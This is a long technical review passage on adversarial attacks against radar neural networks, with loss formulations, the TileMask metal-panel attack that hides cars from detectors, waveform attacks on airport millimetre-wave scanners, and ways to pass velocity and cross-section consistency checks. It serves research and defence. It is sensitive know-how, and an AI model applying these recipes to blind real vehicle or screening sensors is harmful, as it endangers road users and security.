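A spectrogram has many more cells than its signal has samples. Ten seconds of chirps one millisecond apart, as in the Glasgow recordings, give 10,000 complex values. With a window of 200 chirps that moves forward by 20, the signal's short-time Fourier transform (STFT) has 491 columns of 200 cells, or 98,200 values. Neighbouring columns share 180 of their 200 chirps, so their contents must be consistent with each other. *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms* (2018) uses this redundancy to help rebuild a signal from its magnitudes.

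Audio researchers have worked out what the overlap implies. The arrays that an STFT can produce form a subspace with as many dimensions as the signal has samples, here 10,000 out of 98,200. The remaining dimensions correspond to no signal at all, as *Consistent ICA* (2020) explains, and the inverse STFT discards whatever lies in them. *Time-Frequency Phase Retrieval for Audio* (2021) calls an array consistent if it is the STFT of some signal and inconsistent otherwise. Inverting an inconsistent array still yields a signal, but the STFT of that signal differs from the array. With $V$ for the STFT and $V^{+}$ for its inverse, the size of the discrepancy for an edited array $F$ is

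$$\|F - V V^{+} F\|$$

*Adversarial Generation of Time-Frequency Features with application in audio synthesis* (2019) proposes this measure for checking artificial sounds, and it would work equally well for altered radar spectrograms.

If an attacker adds random numbers to every cell in the example, on average only about a tenth of their energy survives the inverse STFT, so the L2 size of the perturbation falls to about a third. An adversarial perturbation isn't random and may keep more or less than that, but an attack on the finished spectrogram isn't designed to favour changes that survive. It may brighten a spot in one column and darken the same spot in the next, whereas a change to the signal affects at least ten neighbouring columns, because every chirp (except near the ends of the recording) falls in ten windows.

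Most networks use only the magnitudes, not the phases. Under mild conditions on the window, a genuine spectrogram's magnitudes over the whole time-frequency plane determine the signal except for one constant phase. *Algorithmic Implementation of Multi-Window STFT Phase Retrieval* (2026) starts from this known result. For finite signals and overlapping windows, the magnitudes determine almost every signal in this way. Finding the signal from its magnitudes is still difficult. But after an attacker edits the magnitudes, usually no signal fits them exactly.

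In range-Doppler maps, by contrast, the Fourier transforms run over separate blocks of samples and produce one cell for each sample. Every edited complex map therefore matches exactly one set of samples, and every edited power map matches infinitely many, one for each choice of phases. If the software pads the samples with zeros before the transform, the map becomes redundant too. Without such padding, the altered gesture frames of Ozbulak and colleagues might match a set of samples, even if no gesture could produce it.

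### Recovering a time signal from an altered picture

In *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples* (2023), Ma and colleagues sought to perturb the radar signal itself as well as its spectrogram image. The attacker is a transmitter trying to prevent a hostile receiver from identifying its waveform. They simulated Barker codes (which switch phase), Costas signals (which hop between frequencies) and linear frequency sweeps. The receiver converts each signal to a coloured spectrogram and classifies it with an image network.

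Their first attack alters the picture, and they found that they could not turn the result back into a signal, because the inverse STFT needs phases that the picture lacks. Their second attack, STDS, takes the real part $R$ and the imaginary part $I$ of the STFT as its variables. At each step the software computes the coloured picture $x$ from $R$ and $I$, obtains the network's loss $J$ and carries the gradient back through the colour map:

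$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial (R,I)} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial (R,I)}$$

After the last step, the inverse STFT converts $R + jI$ to a time signal. Subtracting the original signal from this one gives the perturbation that the transmitter would have to add.

STDS keeps the phases but does not keep the array consistent. It changes $R$ and $I$ freely and inverts them only once, at the end, when the inverse STFT discards the inconsistent part. A receiver that analyses the new signal therefore computes a different array from the one the attack optimised, and the published algorithm has no step that checks for this difference and corrects it. How well the recovered signal works depends on how much the inversion removed, which the discrepancy defined above would measure.

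Ma and colleagues report that STDS fooled the network it was computed on in 80 to 100 per cent of attempts. Across twenty pairings of five source networks with four smaller networks, it fooled the smaller network 59 per cent of the time on average. Nine of the twenty transfer rates are exactly 67 per cent, and none is higher. If the three waveforms are equally common, a network that gives every altered signal the same label is wrong two-thirds of the time. The transfer rates therefore look like those of networks that do this, and ordinary noise might cause it too. A test with random perturbations of the same size would show whether the gradients contributed anything.

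A cleaner method is to treat the time samples as the variables and to compute the STFT afresh at every step. Let $G(m,f)$ be the gradient for the complex value in column $m$ at frequency $f$, and $H$ the number of samples by which the window moves. The gradient for a sample is then

$$\gamma_n = \sum_m w(n-mH)\sum_f G(m,f)\,e^{+j2\pi fn}$$

Each sample collects a contribution from every window that contains it, and these contributions may conflict. The result is always consistent, so no recovery step is needed. However, the attacker has fewer numbers to change, 10,000 instead of 98,200 in the example, and may need a larger perturbation.

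### Universal perturbations of raw samples

In *Universal Adversarial Attacks on the Raw Data*, Valtl and Issakov (2022) computed perturbations directly on raw FMCW samples. They developed three algorithms for universal perturbations, which they call patches, and knew of no earlier ones for raw radar data. The algorithms are also meant as a diagnostic tool for engineers worried about interference from other radars, because they locate the parts of the raw input to which a network is most sensitive.

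Valtl and Issakov attacked networks for two tasks. The gesture recognition network was 97.0 per cent accurate without an attack, and the most effective attack reduced this to 16.5 per cent, close to the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing among eight gestures. At least 83 per cent of the recordings it had labelled correctly must therefore have changed label. The other network steered a vehicle by producing a value between −1 and 1. A steering value isn't simply right or wrong, so the measure is the size of the error instead of a success rate. The attacks shifted the value by up to 0.3, or 15 per cent of the full range, and the steering attack also worked on a demonstrator. Whether an error of 0.3 is dangerous depends on how long it lasts.

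Universal patterns added to raw samples, unlike those added to power maps, have to work despite changes in the echo's phase. When a hand moves by a millimetre, the phase of its echo roughly reverses, so an added wave that strengthened the echo would now weaken it. A pattern that still works on most recordings may be strong enough to drown out the echoes, or it may put power into cells that contain hardly any echo, where the phase makes no difference. Drowning out the echoes would be closer to jamming than to an adversarial example, so the success rate has to be read together with the strength of the patch.

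In *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems*, Guesmi and Alouani (2022) had a similar problem with timing. Their ultra-wideband radar sends very short pulses, and a small convolutional network classifies each 660-sample echo as a car, pedestrian, cyclist or tram with 99.3 per cent accuracy. FGSM perturbations computed separately for each echo, with a limit of 0.002 per sample, caused errors in 93 per cent of cases. A universal pattern needed ten times that limit to reach 89 per cent. PGD did worse than FGSM at the smaller limits, which is unusual and suggests that its steps were too few or too small. All these rates assume that the perturbation lines up exactly with the echo. A slight shift in time made the weaker perturbations useless, as Yuan and colleagues had feared for range profiles in 2019. Like Yuan and colleagues, Guesmi and Alouani designed a pattern to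 work at many positions.

The same approach extends to whole imaging systems. Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, studied scanners of the kind that airports use to check passengers. A single radar moves across a grid of 31,250 positions, and software combines the echoes into an image. The attacker adds a copy of the radar's chirp at each position, multiplied by a complex weight, and chooses the vector of weights $\mathbf{w}$ to minimise

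$$\|\hat\alpha(\mathbf{w}) - \alpha_{\text{target}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{w}\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat\alpha$ is the image the software reconstructs, and $\alpha_{\text{target}}$ is blank if the attacker wants to conceal an object, or shows another object to swap it. The second term limits the power of the added signal. These were simulations, most based on measured waveforms.

Against back-projection, a classical algorithm, the attack reproduced the blank image almost perfectly with 6 per cent of the power of the sensing signal. Concealing an object from five learned algorithms took 1.6 to 12 times the sensing power and gave poorer results. Dorje and colleagues conclude that learned algorithms are more robust, but the comparison favours them for two reasons. Back-projection is linear, so the loss has no false minima, whereas gradient descent on a learned algorithm may stop early and miss a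 better attack. Three of the learned algorithms also worked only on simulated waveforms. The attack targets the image itself, and no classifier or detector processes the image afterwards.

### How an attack on a detector differs

An object detector reports the number of objects and the position and class of each, so an attacker has more possible goals than with a classifier. *RADE-Net* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with the usual structure. For each class $c$, it outputs a confidence $M_c(r,a)$ between 0 and 1 for every cell of range $r$ and azimuth $a$. Cells whose confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$ become candidate objects. For each candidate, the network also outputs eight numbers: three small corrections to the position, the length, width and height of a box, and the sine and cosine of its orientation. Where boxes overlap, the software removes the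 duplicates.

To hide an object from a detector of this kind, an attacker can minimise the excess confidence over the whole set $O$ of cells around it:

$$L_{\text{hide}} = \sum_c\sum_{(r,a)\in O}\max\big(0,\,M_c(r,a)-\tau\big)$$

The loss reaches zero only when no cell passes the threshold for any class. Lowering the strongest cell alone isn't enough, because a neighbour that the software would have discarded as a duplicate may then report the object instead. Inventing an object of class $c$ takes just one cell at the chosen place $(r^*,a^*)$:

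$$L_{\text{invent}} = \max\big(0,\,\tau - M_c(r^*,a^*)\big)$$

The attacker may add a term that keeps the box a plausible size. To move an object by several metres, the attacker can sum the two losses to hide it in one place and create a false detection in another. RADE-Net's position corrections refine the location within a cell, so altering them suits only a short move, during which the confidence must stay above $\tau$.

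A classifier must choose a label, so lowering the score of the correct one always promotes another, whereas a detector may report nothing. Changing "car" to "pedestrian" would be a successful attack on a classifier, but it wouldn't hide the car from a detector. An attack on a detector may also need further terms in the loss to leave other objects in the scene undisturbed. The detector's threshold and duplicate removal have no useful gradient, but the attacker can avoid both by targeting the confidences computed before them.

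### Hiding a car by changing the strength of its echoes

Zhu and colleagues used a hiding loss in *TileMask*. Their main target was the *RODNet* (2021) detector, which takes a sequence of range-azimuth maps and estimates the likelihood of an object at each position. They describe *TileMask* as the first study to attack neural networks for radar object detection by passive reflection.

The attack changes the radar data by way of small metal tiles on the back of a car. Each tile measures 3 cm by 3 cm, and its tilt determines how much of the signal returns to the radar. If $\theta$ is the angle between the direction of strongest reflection and the direction of the receiver, the amplitude of the echo is proportional to $\exp(-\theta^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ depends on the material. The attacker minimises

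$$M(X') + \alpha L_{\text{area}} + \beta L_{\text{tilt}},\qquad X' = F(S_{\text{car}} + S_{\text{tiles}} + S_{\text{scene}})$$

$M$ is the detector's confidence in the car, $F$ stands for the range and angle Fourier transforms, and the $S$ terms are the signals from the car, the tiles and the surroundings. The other two terms of the loss keep the total area and the average tilt small. The gradient runs from the confidence through the network and both transforms to each tile's signal, and then to the tile's tilt.

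The attacker controls only the strength of the echoes from certain spots on the car, between zero and full reflection. The number of tiled panels is a whole number and has no gradient, so Zhu and colleagues alternate between adjusting the tilts by gradient descent and removing the tiles that matter least. They find those tiles by scaling each spot's echo in stages down to zero and up to full reflection, and averaging the gradients of the confidence across the stages.

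For the digital tests, they sampled 200 scenes from SemanticKITTI, a public set of lidar recordings. They treated each lidar point as a small reflector and estimated its orientation, area and material to simulate the radar signal from each background. The simulated radar then approached the car from 20 m to 2 m. Two panels with a total area of 0.06 m² hid the car in 92 per cent of the frames, although none of the scenes had been used to design the panels. In the eight scenes reported individually, the detector found the car in 90 to 97 per cent of frames without the panels and in 6 to 10 per cent with them, so ordinary misses explain little of the effect.

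Zhu and colleagues also built the panels and drove a real radar towards the car, and the success rate was 93 per cent. This physical test was a check on the simulation, which might have overstated the attack's success because it used the same model of reflection for both design and testing.

When the researchers searched without gradients, using differential evolution, success fell to 43 per cent, even with more than twice the panel area. They also injected a strong false echo into the received signals, following an earlier spoofing method that deceives simpler radar processing, but the detector missed the car in only 15 per cent of frames. Adding power near the car is evidently much less effective than changing the pattern of its echoes.

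Zhu and colleagues repeated the attack on three other detectors. For the transfer tests, they used the panels designed for RODNet. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the car stayed hidden.

| Detector | Area of panels designed for it (m²) | Panels designed for it | Panels designed for RODNet | After defensive retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RODNet | 0.06 | 92 | – | 34 |
| RODNet-hgwi | 0.14 | 87 | 65 | 30 |
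| RODCSN | 0.11 | 85 | 50 | 35 |
| SENet | 0.15 | 95 | 72 | 46 |

Panel area acts as the perturbation budget here, and it differs from row to row. The panels for the other detectors are about twice as large as those for RODNet, so these detectors may be harder to fool even though the success rates are similar. The attacks transfer better than most attacks between gesture or gait networks. Two likely reasons are that hiding is an untargeted goal and that the panels cover spots with strong echoes, which Zhu and colleagues found detectors rely on most.

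In the simulations, the same panels also hid two other saloons in 85 and 89 per cent of frames, compared with 94 and 90 per cent for panels designed for those cars. They hid a sport utility vehicle, whose shape reflects radar differently, in 38 per cent of frames, compared with 93 per cent for panels designed for it.

The defence trains the detector to rely on more of the car's surface. Zhu and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for relying more on the most influential 30 per cent of the surface than on the rest, and randomly varied the echoes from those influential parts. This reduced the attack's success rate to between 30 and 46 per cent. The result is promising but hard to interpret, because they don't make clear whether they designed new panels for the retrained networks. If they reused the old panels, they mostly tested whether an attack designed for the original networks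 transfers to the retrained ones.

### Detectors that read larger tensors

All four detectors in *TileMask* take range-azimuth maps as input. As of December 2026, no published gradient attack appears to target an object detector that uses a full range-azimuth-Doppler tensor or a 4D tensor with elevation. Developers test these detectors in fog, rain and snow instead.

The closest work shows little about what such an attack would achieve. In *AOHDL*, Akhtar, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked a network that estimates a target's range and velocity from range-Doppler features and radar echoes. The attack reduced the network's accuracy only from 99.40 to 97.52 per cent, and adversarial training restored it to 99.10. Gradient attacks have damaged other radar networks much more, so the small drop is more likely due to a weak attack than to a robust network. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar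 Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) altered the radar points fed to two detectors that combine radar with a camera, and found little effect. But they used no gradients, and they attribute the result mainly to the detectors' dependence on the camera.

There are reasons to expect tensor detectors to be easy to fool. Leitgeb and colleagues compress each frame of K-Radar from 260 MB to 21 MB by taking one maximum over elevation and another over velocity. Even at eight bytes per number, this leaves 2.6 million inputs, five times as many as in a whole gesture recording. For a linear classifier with that many inputs, a perturbation whose signs match those of the weights would be about 1,600 times as effective as random changes of the same size. An attacker who had to work on the full tensor would face the problem with maxima described earlier, and would find it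 easier to create a false object than to hide a real one. The experiment would be straightforward, since the code for RADE-Net is public and the gradient can be computed from its confidence map.

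## 2023–2025: attacks on voxels, heatmaps and radar point clouds

Tensors such as those in K-Radar contain millions of numbers, each of which an attacker can change slightly. A threshold detector reduces a tensor to a point cloud of perhaps only a few dozen detections. Some networks count these detections in grid cells, and others process them as a list. Attacks designed for images must be adapted to work on either kind of network.

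### Networks that count points

A voxel is one cell of a three-dimensional grid. Singh, Sandha and colleagues (2019), in *RadHAR*, divided the space in front of a millimetre-wave radar into 10 by 32 by 32 voxels and counted the detections in each. They recorded people boxing, doing jumping jacks, jumping, squatting and walking. Each input to their networks covers two seconds, or 60 frames, and contains 614,400 counts. Their best network, which applies convolutions to each frame and then a recurrent layer across the frames, identified the activity with 92 per cent accuracy.

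Xie and colleagues attacked activity recognition in a 2023 paper, using these five activities and a second data set of 14 exercises. *Universal Targeted Adversarial Attacks Against mmWave-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a book chapter by most of the same researchers, also covers both common types of network, those that take voxels and those that take heatmaps. A heatmap is an array of received power, like the range-Doppler and range-azimuth maps of earlier attacks. Its values vary almost continuously, so PGD and similar methods work on it without modification. Voxel counts are whole numbers, and most are zero.

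### Perturbations that survive rounding

If each frame contains 20 detections, a two-second input has 1,200 points, which occupy at most 0.2 per cent of the voxels. If an attacker applies FGSM with a limit of 0.4 and rounds the result to whole numbers, every count returns to its original value. With a limit of 0.6, each change rounds to a whole point, and if half the gradients are positive, the attack adds about 300,000 false points to the 1,200 genuine ones. Any limit between 0.4 and 0.6 also produces either no change or one this large.

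Rounding caused much less trouble in the gesture attacks of Ozbulak and colleagues, because a radar frame stored as an image has 256 levels and one level is a small step. A voxel may never contain more than two or three points, so adding one point covers much of the range in the training data. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so it is an unreliable guide to the effect of adding a whole point.

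Xie and colleagues therefore added a loss that keeps the sample adversarial after rounding. If $x$ is the array of counts, $\delta$ the perturbation and $t$ the chosen label, a simple loss of this kind is

$$J(x+\delta,\,t) + \beta\,J\big(\mathrm{round}(x+\delta),\,t\big)$$

The first term guides the search through fractional values, and the second penalises a perturbation that works only before rounding. The constant $\beta$ sets their relative weight. Rounding, like a threshold detector, has no useful gradient, so the attacker can treat it as having a slope of 1. Successive steps then raise an empty voxel from 0 to 0.2 and 0.4 without changing the rounded sample, until the value passes 0.5 and a point appears.

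Whether an attacker has to round depends on where they alter the data. The processed RadHAR data set occupies about 70 GB for 15,635 inputs, or between seven and eight bytes per count, which suggests that the files store the counts as 64-bit numbers that allow fractions. An attacker who overwrote such a file could write 0.3 of a point into a voxel, and the network would process it normally. But detectors only produce whole points, so a simple check for fractions would expose the change. An attacker who alters the detections before the software counts them has to work in whole points from the start.

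### Keeping the changes near the body

Whole points scattered around an empty room would also look suspicious, and a program that groups detections into clusters might discard them as noise. Xie and colleagues included terms that keep the changes compact and close to the body. Penalties with this effect can take the form

$$\lambda_1\sum_p |\delta_p|\,\|p-\bar p\|^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_p |\delta_p|\,D(p)$$

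The sums run over the voxels $p$ of a frame. In the first term, $\bar p$ is the average position of the changes, so the penalty grows as they spread out. In the second, $D(p)$ is the distance from $p$ to the nearest voxel that contains a genuine point. Adding a point one voxel from an arm increases this term by $\lambda_2$, and adding it twelve voxels away increases it by $12\lambda_2$. The software can compute $D$ once, before the attack begins, since the genuine points do not move.

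These penalties limit which voxels the attacker can choose, which probably makes the attack harder, but they do not make the points physically possible. For example, an extra cluster beside a squatting person may have the right size and position, but no body part would appear there for three frames and vanish in the fourth.

### Universal perturbations of voxels

In the 2023 paper, Xie and colleagues report that their targeted attacks with universal perturbations succeed more than 90 per cent of the time on average. Ordinary errors explain little of this. They would account for about 2 percentage points if the attacked models were as accurate as Singh and colleagues' best network, with five activities and a wrong label chosen at random.

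An attacker usually builds a universal pattern by going through many recordings in turn. If the current pattern doesn't produce the desired label for a recording, the attacker computes the extra change needed, adds it to the pattern and clips the sum to the permitted size. The process ends when the pattern works on a large enough share of the recordings.

A universal pattern for voxels has to consist mainly of added points, because subtracting a point from an empty voxel has no effect and the occupied voxels change with every movement. A fixed pattern can also stay close to the body only if people stand in much the same place. It may also need many more points than a perturbation computed for a single recording. Guesmi and Alouani needed ten times the limit for a universal perturbation of ultra-wideband echoes. For voxels, the corresponding limit would be on the number of points added and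 removed.

RadHAR's windows start every ten frames and overlap, which causes the same difficulty for an attack on a live stream as in the hospital monitor of Yang and colleagues. A universal pattern that repeats every ten frames could avoid this difficulty, because every window would contain it in the same position and one continuous stream of false points would work for all of them. The repetition would reduce the number of values the attacker can choose from 614,400 to 102,400.

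Without overlap, RadHAR's 3,538 test windows would number only 642.

### A substitute trained on the target's answers

For the black-box attack, Xie and colleagues trained a substitute network by distillation. The attacker sends recordings to the target network and notes the probability $p_c$ that it gives each activity $c$. The substitute, whose own probabilities are $q_c$, learns to reproduce them by minimising

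$$-\sum_c p_c \ln q_c$$

The attacker then computes the perturbation on the substitute and relies on it transferring to the target. The target's probabilities reveal more than its labels do. If the target gives a recording 0.70 for squats, 0.25 for jumping and 0.05 for everything else, the substitute learns that the recording lies near the boundary with jumping, which is where an attacker would want to push it. Defensive distillation also trains one model on another's probabilities, but does so to defend against attacks.

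Unlike the black-box attackers of Ozbulak and colleagues, this attacker needs access to the target's outputs. A fitness tracker that displays only the name of the exercise would reveal far less with each output, and one that limits the number of recordings it accepts would slow the attacker. The abstract of the 2024 chapter describes the attacks as effective but gives no separate success rate for the black-box case.

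### What a change does inside a PointNet

Counting points in a grid discards their exact positions, and in RadHAR it also discards the velocity and intensity that the radar recorded for each one. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, designed a network that avoids the grid and takes the list of points directly. The order of the list carries no meaning, so the network must give the same answer for every order. It first applies the same small network $h$ to each point $x_i$ separately, which turns the point into $K$ numbers, or features. For each feature it then keeps only the largest value found among all the points, and a second network $\gamma$ classifies the result:

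$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \gamma\Big(\max_i h(x_i)\Big)$$

*2D Car Detection in Radar Data with PointNets* applied this design to automotive radar in 2019. Each point has two coordinates, a radial velocity corrected for the motion of the car carrying the radar, and a radar cross-section. The network classifies the points as car or clutter and estimates a box around each car.

*Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (2023) divides attacks on point clouds into those that add, remove and shift points. These affect a PointNet differently because it takes the maximum of each feature over all points. For example, a network with only two features might receive three detections, A, B and C, for which $h$ gives the values (0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.3).

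| Change to the list | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 (from A) | 0.7 (from B) |
| Delete C | 0.9 (from A) | 0.7 (from B) |
| Delete A | 0.5 (from C) | 0.7 (from B) |
| Add D, with values (0.4, 1.2) | 0.9 (from A) | 1.2 (from D) |
| Move A until its values are (0.3, 0.8) | 0.5 (from C) | 0.8 (from A) |

Deleting a point can only lower features, adding one can only raise them, and moving one can do both. Deleting C changes nothing, because C supplies neither maximum. Qi and colleagues prove that a subset of at most $K$ points, which they call the critical points, determines the network's output. If the critical points remain, an attacker can delete any of the others, or add points whose features don't exceed the existing maxima, without changing the output.

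The gradient has the same structure. Let $u_k$ be the maximum of feature $k$ and $i^*(k)$ the point that supplies it. The gradient for point $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{k\,:\,i^*(k)=i} \frac{\partial J}{\partial u_k}\,\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_i}$$

The sum is empty for a point that supplies no maximum, so its gradient is zero and the first step of an attack does not move it. Attacks can therefore succeed by moving very few points. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) shows a 1,024-point shape that PointNet misclassified after 15 points were moved. Tan and Kotthaus (2023), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, often needed to move only one point.

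Deleting a point has no gradient, since a point is either in the cloud or not. An attacker can instead estimate how much each point contributes to the model's output and delete the most important ones first. To add points, the attacker can start with slightly displaced copies of existing points, which hardly change the features, and then move the copies by gradient descent.

Qi and colleagues use the critical points to explain PointNet's robustness, but their argument suits dense clouds better than radar. When a thousand points cover a chair, deleting a critical one usually leaves a neighbour with nearly the same features. A car may return only 20 detections. If the network has 200 features, each detection supplies ten of them on average, and the next-highest value for a feature may come from the other end of the car. Losing one detection could then change the output considerably, whether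 an attacker removes it or it falls just below the detection threshold. However, such losses also occur throughout a radar PointNet's training data, so the network may learn to tolerate them.

Many implementations require a fixed number of points and fill a short list by repeating some of them. The copies are harmless on clean data because they don't change a maximum taken over the points. But if software pads a list of 20 detections to 64, an attacker can move the 44 copies and leave every genuine detection in place. This effectively adds 44 points without changing the length of the list, and it resembles the padding attack on gesture frames. The same remedy works because the software can check that the copies still match their originals.

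### Changing velocity and cross-section

Most point clouds in computer vision contain only positions. *Defense-PointNet* (2020) notes that attacks designed for images mostly do not work on them, because there are no pixel values to modify unless the points have other features. Radar points have such features, so an attacker can change the velocity or cross-section of detections without moving them. A plot of the positions would not show the change.

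In a PointNet, velocity and cross-section are additional coordinates of each point, so changing one of them is mathematically the same as moving the point, and the gradient has the same form. The effect depends on how much the network relies on that coordinate. *Towards Pedestrian Detection in Radar Point Clouds with PointNets* perturbed radar points to measure this reliance, and compared four methods of processing them. Doppler velocity was the most important feature for detecting pedestrians, although the surroundings also mattered. A gradient attack on the velocities of a pedestrian's points should therefore be effective.

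In *Adversarial Attack on Automotive Radar Point Cloud Classifiers*, Hadad, Stainvas and Bilik (2025) carried out a gradient attack of this general kind. Their classifier, R-PointNet, adds radar-specific features to a PointNet and classifies a target from points collected over a few frames. Their radar-specific attack, R-C&W, is named after Carlini and Wagner. Others had already adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack to shift the points of ordinary point clouds, and *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018) reports that every attempt succeeded within an acceptable limit on the perturbation.

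Hadad and colleagues tested R-C&W on recorded radar measurements and concluded that an indistinguishable perturbation can "dramatically" degrade classification. Their abstract does not include an accuracy or success rate, a list of the radar features, which of them the attack changes, or a limit on the size of the changes. An attack on several attributes at once needs a rule for weighing changes in metres against changes in metres per second and decibels, and the strength of the result depends on that rule.

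"Indistinguishable" is also harder to interpret for radar point clouds than for photographs. People can see whether two photographs look alike, but they cannot tell by eye whether a detection with a cross-section of 7 decibels should have had 5. Software can judge this better, because a point's attributes depend on each other and on those of its neighbours.

### Do the velocities fit one motion?

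A radar measures only the part of an object's velocity that points towards or away from it. If a rigid body moves without rotating, all its points share one velocity $(V_x, V_y)$, where $x$ points straight ahead of the radar. The radial velocity of a point at azimuth $\theta_i$ is then

$$v_i = V_x\cos\theta_i + V_y\sin\theta_i$$

The radial velocities of all the points must therefore be consistent with the same two unknowns, $V_x$ and $V_y$. Two points at different angles are enough to calculate them, and the radial velocity of every further point can be checked against the result.

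A car about 10 m away that recedes at $V_x = 3$ m/s and moves sideways at $V_y = 8$ m/s would produce radial velocities of 1.57, 3.00 and 4.34 m/s at $-10$, 0 and 10 degrees. A check that required equal velocities would therefore reject an unaltered recording. If an attacker changes the middle value to 4.00 m/s, the outer two still imply the original $V_x$ and $V_y$, and hence 3.00 m/s in the middle. The 1 m/s discrepancy is about ten times the velocity resolution of the radar with a 20 ms frame. Three points are enough to detect the inconsistency, but the software needs more to identify which point was altered.

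The formula also holds for a car that is turning. Rotation at a rate $\omega$ about a centre at $(x_c, y_c)$ gives each point an additional velocity, but its radial part again has the form of a cosine and a sine term:

$$v_i = (V_x + \omega y_c)\cos\theta_i + (V_y - \omega x_c)\sin\theta_i$$

The software's fitted values no longer match the car's actual velocity, but the points are still consistent with each other. A rigid car therefore passes the test whether or not it turns, as long as it moves on flat ground.

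An attacker who knows about the check can satisfy it by changing all the velocities together. Setting all three detections to 3.00 m/s fits a car that drives almost straight away from the radar, with a discrepancy of less than 0.05 m/s. In a gradient attack, $V_x$ and $V_y$ become the variables in place of the individual velocities:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial V_x} = \sum_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial v_i}\cos\theta_i,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial V_y} = \sum_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial v_i}\sin\theta_i$$

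For a car with 20 detections, the attacker now controls two numbers instead of 20. The attacker can still make small independent changes below the radar's velocity resolution, because the check has to tolerate measurement error.

Collecting points over several frames, as in R-PointNet, further constrains the attacker. At 20 frames per second, the crossing car moves 1.6 m sideways between the first frame and the fifth. If the altered velocities show no sideways motion, they don't match the positions, so the attacker has to shift the positions too. The mismatch is less clear in practice because a radar may receive its strongest echo from the bumper in one frame and from a wheel arch in the next.

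The same relationship applies when an attacker moves a whole object. A car driving straight ahead at 10 m/s has a radial velocity of 10 m/s directly in front of the radar, but only 8.7 m/s at an angle of 30 degrees. Wu and colleagues describe HyperDet, a detector trained on data in which objects are relocated and their Doppler values kept consistent. An attacker could use the same correction to make a relocated car pass the check.

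Some real objects fail a check that all their points have consistent velocities. The top of a rolling wheel moves forward at twice the speed of the car, while the part touching the road is stationary. A pedestrian's legs swing at different speeds from the body. The check must therefore allow some points to disagree, and an attacker can hide altered points among them. It is weakest for pedestrians, the class for which velocity was the most critical feature.

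The check also depends on distance. At 50 m, a car 1.8 m wide covers only two degrees, so even a sideways speed of 8 m/s changes the radial velocity by no more than 0.14 m/s from the centre to either edge. All its rigid parts must then have almost the same radial velocity, which makes a single altered point easy to find, but the radar can hardly determine $V_y$ from one frame.

### Does the cross-section fit the distance?

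The strength of an echo depends on distance as well as on the object. If a radar transmits power $P_t$ through an antenna of gain $G$, an object at distance $d$ with cross-section $\sigma$ returns

$$P = \frac{P_t\,G^2\lambda^2\,\sigma}{(4\pi)^3 d^4}$$

The signal weakens with the square of the distance on the way out and again on the way back, which produces the fourth power. To report a cross-section, the radar's software measures $P$ and solves for $\sigma$, so at a fixed received power the reported value is proportional to $d^4$. Moving a point from 50 to 55 m therefore changes its implied cross-section by

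$$40\log_{10}\frac{55}{50} \approx 1.7\ \text{dB}$$

If an attacker moves a point with a radar cross-section of 10 m² from 50 m to 55 m without changing its received power, the cross-section should rise to 14.6 m². If it stays at 10 m², the point's power, distance and cross-section no longer agree.

Moving a point by 10 cm changes the implied cross-section by only 0.03 dB at 50 m and 0.34 dB at 5 m, so the check is more useful for large displacements and nearby objects.

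The check also requires the received power, which many point lists omit. The 2019 car detector receives a cross-section for each point but no power, while RadHAR's raw files contain an intensity in decibels but no cross-section. Software cannot compare the two values if one is missing, so an attacker can change the cross-section freely within a plausible range. That range is wide because, according to Wu and colleagues, the cross-section varies with an object's material, shape and pose and with the angle of incidence.

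Even without the power, a point's cross-section still has a lower limit, because the detection must have been strong enough to pass the radar's threshold. If a radar can only just detect 1 m² at 100 m, the weakest object it can detect in the same direction at 150 m has a cross-section of $1.5^4 \approx 5.1$ m², so a point there with a cross-section of 2 m² should not exist. Checking this limit catches an attacker who adds faint points at long range or reduces the cross-section of distant ones, but it does not restrict increases.

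Raw point lists also contain simpler redundancies. In the sample record published by Singh and colleagues, a detection has coordinates $x = 8.650$ m and $y = 6.926$ m, along with a separately listed range of 11.067 m and bearing of 38.68 degrees. The coordinates imply the same bearing and a range of 11.081 m, which is within 2 cm of the listed value. An attacker who shifts $x$ by half a metre without updating the range leaves an obvious error. In the same record, a velocity of 0 falls in Doppler bin 8. If zero is in the middle of the scale, there are only about 16 bins, and rounding to the nearest bin would erase a small change in velocity, just as it erases a fraction of a point in a voxel.

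All these checks have to run before the software discards the attributes they compare. A voxel grid that contains only counts has no velocities, intensities or cross-sections, so a false cluster in it can be checked only against the usual shape and movement of a body.

### Large changes without gradients

Zhou and colleagues studied camera-radar fusion without using gradients, and their changes to radar points would violate several of these constraints. They introduced errors of up to 200 per cent in the points' distances, deleted up to 70 per cent of the points, or added up to 50 per cent more. A 200 per cent error can move a point from 50 to 150 m, which at fixed received power would multiply its implied radar cross-section by 81 (19 dB).

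Even so, the two object detectors lost little accuracy. CRN, the more accurate one, had a mean average precision of 0.575 on a scale from 0 to 1. This fell to 0.530 with the largest distance errors, 0.559 with 70 per cent of the points missing and 0.537 with 50 per cent more points. RADIANT started at 0.380 and never lost more than 0.015. Adding 10 per cent more points slightly improved both detectors, so differences below 0.01 probably mean little. Three networks that estimate the distance to every part of the scene depended more directly on the radar, and the largest distance errors raised their average error by 13 to 21 per cent.

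Zhou and colleagues explain that detectors of this type commonly propose objects from the camera image, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. Most misplaced points therefore never reach the final stage. An attacker with access to gradients could place false points inside the proposals, where the detector would keep them, or alter points it already keeps.

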